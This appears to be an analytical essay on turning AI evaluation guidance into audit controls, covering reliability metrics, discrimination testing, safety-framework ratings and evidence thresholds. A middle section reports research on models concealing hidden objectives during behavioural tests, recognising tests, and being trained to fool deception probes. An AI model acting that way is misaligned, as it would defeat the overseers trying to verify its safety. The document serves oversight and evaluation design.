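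A similar study of AI would be feasible for ordinary applications. One laboratory could measure harmful answers from a few hundred certified and uncertified products, before and after certification. Studying frontier developers this way would be much harder, because there are few of them and the harms that matter most have hardly ever happened.

### What disappears on the way into a control

Controls tend to replace judgement with a yes-or-no check because auditors have to defend their findings, and it is easier to prove that a reason is missing than that it is bad. Over time, "choose a suitable benchmark" becomes "record why you chose the benchmark", which any reason satisfies.

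Defenders of controls can fairly reply that nobody could check the unwritten judgement either. A control can also require one specialist to make the judgement and another to challenge it. Controls also don't have to impose the same test on everyone. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework is meant to be customisable for many kinds of AI, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). But tailored tests make suppliers harder to compare, which partly undoes one of the gains from using controls.

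People can also treat proof that a test took place as a substitute for its result. "Run the test before release" is complete once somebody signs, even if the result is bad and people still disagree about what to do. Outside reviews don't necessarily help. Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company to a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

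One remedy is to keep the two findings separate, as *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes for AI in physical machines such as self-driving cars. The auditor's verdict on whether the company conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 stays the same, and a separate diagnosis of the system is added alongside it. The method has been tried retrospectively on an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi, but this is weak evidence because anyone applying it already knew the outcome.

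A table of controls has a column for the requirement but usually none for caveats, so they get lost. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by Princeton researchers, gives an example where this would matter. An agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not if it acts alone. A control that requires "accuracy of at least 90 per cent" leaves out the condition that a person checks the work.

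The people who most need the caveat may be the least likely to look for it in the original guidance. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly feed into insurance, credentials and legal compliance, and asks NIST to consider readers without technical training. The drafter can usually keep a caveat by rewriting it as a limit on the result's scope, such as "This result supports use only where a nurse confirms each decision." An auditor can then check whether a nurse confirms each decision.

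### What the tests leave out

Whatever is easy to score tends to crowd out the rest, because teams work towards the figure that the control names. For benchmarks that figure is usually accuracy. The Princeton researchers told NIST that its draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, concentrates on capability and needs to treat reliability as a separate objective. They divide reliability into four parts:

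- *consistency*, whether an agent does the same thing when given the same task again
- *robustness*, whether it copes with reworded instructions or a failing tool
- *predictability*, whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong
- *safety*, how bad its failures are

The evidence comes from 14 models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tested in more than 500 benchmark runs with twelve measures of reliability. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and newer models may do better.

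Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose each completes 70 of 100 tasks in one run. The first always completes the same 70, while the second has a 70 per cent chance of completing any given task. If each agent tries every task five times, the first will complete 70 tasks in all five runs and the second only about 17, since 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. A control that requires a score of 70 per cent in a single run would pass both.

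This objection is a reason for better controls, because evaluators can automate most of these measures too. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded instructions and simulated faults. They also had a language model check complete records of the agents' work for broken rules, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in one customer-service benchmark. Because that model is an automated grader, evaluators need to check its judgments against people's.

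Harms that the guidance never mentions are harder to recover. If drafters build controls by splitting the guidance's sentences, a harm with no sentence gets no control, and no failed check reveals the gap. NFHA and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups told NIST that discrimination could be missed this way. NFHA had tested whether language models showed racial bias when recommending homes, including *steering*, or directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of the buyers' race. It concluded that the riskiest decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure.

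Suppose a housing assistant suggests homes that match the buyer's budget and desired number of bedrooms 98 per cent of the time, for black and white buyers alike. It could still suggest homes in different neighbourhoods to the two groups. Only a test that submits pairs of requests, identical except for the buyer's race, would reveal this.

The groups want NIST to call for monitoring after release and for tests of unequal treatment and unequal outcomes in areas such as housing, lending and employment. They also want it to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm. They don't consider automated tests sufficient on their own. When NFHA's staff read the raw data, they found invented facts and broken prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

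NIST's guide to benchmarks can't cover every harm, and civil rights law applies whether or not the guide mentions it. A firm that builds its controls from the guide alone will therefore have no evidence about discrimination when a regulator asks for it. The drafter should list the harms that the source document leaves out and refer each one to someone responsible for dealing with it.

### Claims that a model's outputs can't prove

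Evaluators can at least test reliability and discrimination by watching what a model does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some claims lie beyond any test of this kind. Their position paper reasons as follows:

1. Laws and guidance increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control, and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
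2. Behavioural tests, including red-teaming, only observe a model's outputs under test conditions.
3. A model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. A clean record therefore can't establish that the objective is absent.

A safety claim is called *fragile* if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true.

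#### How they surveyed the rules

Seth and Sankarapu compiled 17 governance instruments from 13 jurisdictions and four other entries for comparison. For each entry, they estimated how much access to a model its evidence would require, from observing outputs to examining the model's internals, and compared this with the access outside evaluators usually get.

| Verdict | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
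| Green and amber | Outsiders can check some of the claims now | 1: Singapore's framework with AI Verify |
| Amber | Outsiders could check the claims in part, with special access | 16, including Article 55 of the EU AI Act |
| Red | Outsiders lack the access they would need | 3: the AI Act's high-risk rules, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, the vetoed bill before it |
| None | Not coded | 1: a United Nations resolution |

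The survey is weaker than the argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four entries against the original legal texts. Their text refers to four red entries, but their table has three. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. SB 53 and Article 55 have the same access code but different colours, so the colours must partly reflect Seth and Sankarapu's view of how demanding each law's claims are. They infer from what they call an "implicit technical assumption" that SB 53 requires showing that hidden objectives are absent.

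#### What they conclude

Seth and Sankarapu would keep behavioural tests, which they consider sufficient for showing that a model has a capability or for measuring bias. They want legal texts to specify what such tests can establish and to treat claims about hidden properties separately. They also want developers to add evidence from inside the model, voluntarily at first.

The paper's proposed pilot combines three kinds of internal evidence. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that looks for a concept in the model's internal activity. *Activation patching* replaces part of that activity to see whether the behaviour changes. The third compares the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat all three in a sealed computing environment, check the results against minimum scores fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. By the paper's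 estimate, parts of this are possible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

#### What a defender of testing can answer

The third step holds only for a model that hides perfectly. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that thorough testing would expose such an objective 30 per cent of the time. After a clean result, the chance is

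(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7 per cent

If the tests would expose it 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, so tests can count as evidence of absence. But nobody knows the exposure rate, and it probably falls as models get better at recognising tests.

A defender can also say that the laws require less than the paper assumes. Many require a documented process, which regulators in other fields also accept because complete proof is impossible. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be partly deliberate. Another answer is to limit what a model could do even if it had bad objectives, for instance by restricting its permissions. Seth and Sankarapu accept this as a useful addition, but point out that it protects people only while the restrictions hold.

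Internal evidence also has problems. Seth and Sankarapu cite work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, such a probe would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. A developer might also train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their method is this kind of worry, that it would only make weak assurance look scientific.

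The argument is convincing for claims of absence but has little bearing on the grader control, which concerns answers that people can read. The practical lesson is to word claims so that an auditor can check them, as in "We found no sign of a hidden objective in these tests" rather than "the model has no hidden objectives".

### How much evidence a decision needs

Even where tests are the right kind of evidence, an organisation may not have enough of it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, start from the decision that somebody has to make. They write Conf(D | E) for the confidence that evidence E gives in decision D, and τ(D) for the confidence that the decision requires. The organisation should act only if

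Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

If confidence falls below the threshold τ, the organisation has an *evaluability gap*. It can then gather more evidence, add safeguards or wait. It should set τ beforehand, and set it higher where people could get hurt.

In one example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94 per cent accuracy. One introduced the model at random, so it can compare results with and without it. That hospital also logs every case where a doctor overrules the model, and keeps the records for outsiders to inspect. The other let doctors use the model as they liked and has only the accuracy figure, so only the first hospital can defend keeping the model.

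Srivastava and Sah list six properties that evidence should have. Here they are with invented entries for a triage assistant:

| Property | Question | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Can anyone see the outcomes? | Log each urgency level and the final diagnosis |
| Attributability | Did the AI cause them? | Start with half the wards, chosen at random |
| Intervenability | Can staff change or stop the system? | Let the charge nurse switch it off |
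| Verifiability | Can an outsider repeat the analysis? | Keep the data and the method for an auditor |
| Calibration | Are people right as often as they claim? | Compare past confidence with what happened |
| Temporal validity | Does the evidence still apply? | Repeat the test after each new version |

They find that ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI RMF contain comparatively little explicit material on the last two, so a drafter may have to add them. Checking calibration takes time. A developer that states its confidence before each of four releases a year will have only 20 statements to check after five years. If it claims 95 per cent confidence each time, it should expect to be wrong once, and two mistakes would be only weak evidence of overconfidence.

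For ageing evidence, they offer a rough formula:

Conf(t) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

The evidence lasts about three and a half months if confidence starts at 0.95, decays at a rate λ of 0.05 a month and must stay at or above 0.80. Srivastava and Sah stress that the curve is only an illustration and that real evidence often expires suddenly, for example when a developer retrains the model.

The framework is untested. It has no single method for calculating confidence, no method for combining safety evidence with fairness evidence, and no way to deal with firms that manipulate their evidence. No auditor could issue a finding against τ today. The six questions are still useful to someone drafting a control, particularly the question about causes, which most AI evaluations omit.

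### What developers have promised so far

Outsiders can hold a company only to evidence that it has agreed to produce. The SaferAI ratings measure how much evidence that is. Stelling and colleagues scored each company's safety framework on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 per cent on one it met fully. A commitment worded "we may consider" scored less than one worded "we will". One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the results.

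| Area | Median | Best company | Best of every company combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33 per cent, followed by G42 (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and NVIDIA (16 each), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). The last column uses the highest score any company earned on each criterion. A company could therefore score three times the median by copying promises its competitors have already made.

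The frameworks were weakest on things a control can't supply by itself. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. If a company hasn't defined this, an auditor has nothing to compare test results with. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

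These are ratings of documents, so a careful company that writes little down will score badly. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present but not whether it was good, so a threshold set far too high could still earn points. The results also depend on how strictly the raters judge. METR was more generous, counting nine companies that set a time or frequency for evaluations, while Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve 10 per cent or less for committing to a regular schedule. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 version, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

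There is a case for vague promises because the science is young, and a rigid commitment may force a company to keep running a test that no longer works. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible frameworks may suit companies that are still learning how to manage these risks. But California and the EU now use the frameworks to hold companies to account, and copying "as appropriate" into a control doesn't make it any easier to enforce.

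### A short test for any control

Could a firm pass this control while failing the purpose of the guidance? A reviewer can find out in three steps:

1. Write down the purpose in one sentence, with its caveats, from the guidance and not from the control.
2. Imagine a firm that wants to pass, won't forge anything, and would rather not know the answer. Describe the cheapest way for it to comply.
3. If the purpose fails, change the control. If no change would help, narrow the claim that the control supports.

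| Control | Cheapest way to pass | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The grader agrees with people on 90% of answers. | Use a grader that misses 40% of the harmful ones. | Set the pass mark on harmful answers caught. |
| The agent completes 90% of its tasks. | Run each task once and hope for a lucky day. | Run each task five times and count those it completes every time. |
| The housing assistant scores 95% on a benchmark. | Pick a benchmark that never mentions race. | Add pairs of requests that differ only in the buyer's race. |
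| Tests show that the model has no hidden objectives. | Run tests that the model can easily recognise. | Make the tests more realistic, and claim only that they found no sign of one. |

The strong version of the grader control does well on the second step, but a firm could comply fully and still choose 1,000 requests that no attacker would send. A separate control should cover how the team chooses its requests, because even a perfect grader can't correct for unrealistic ones.
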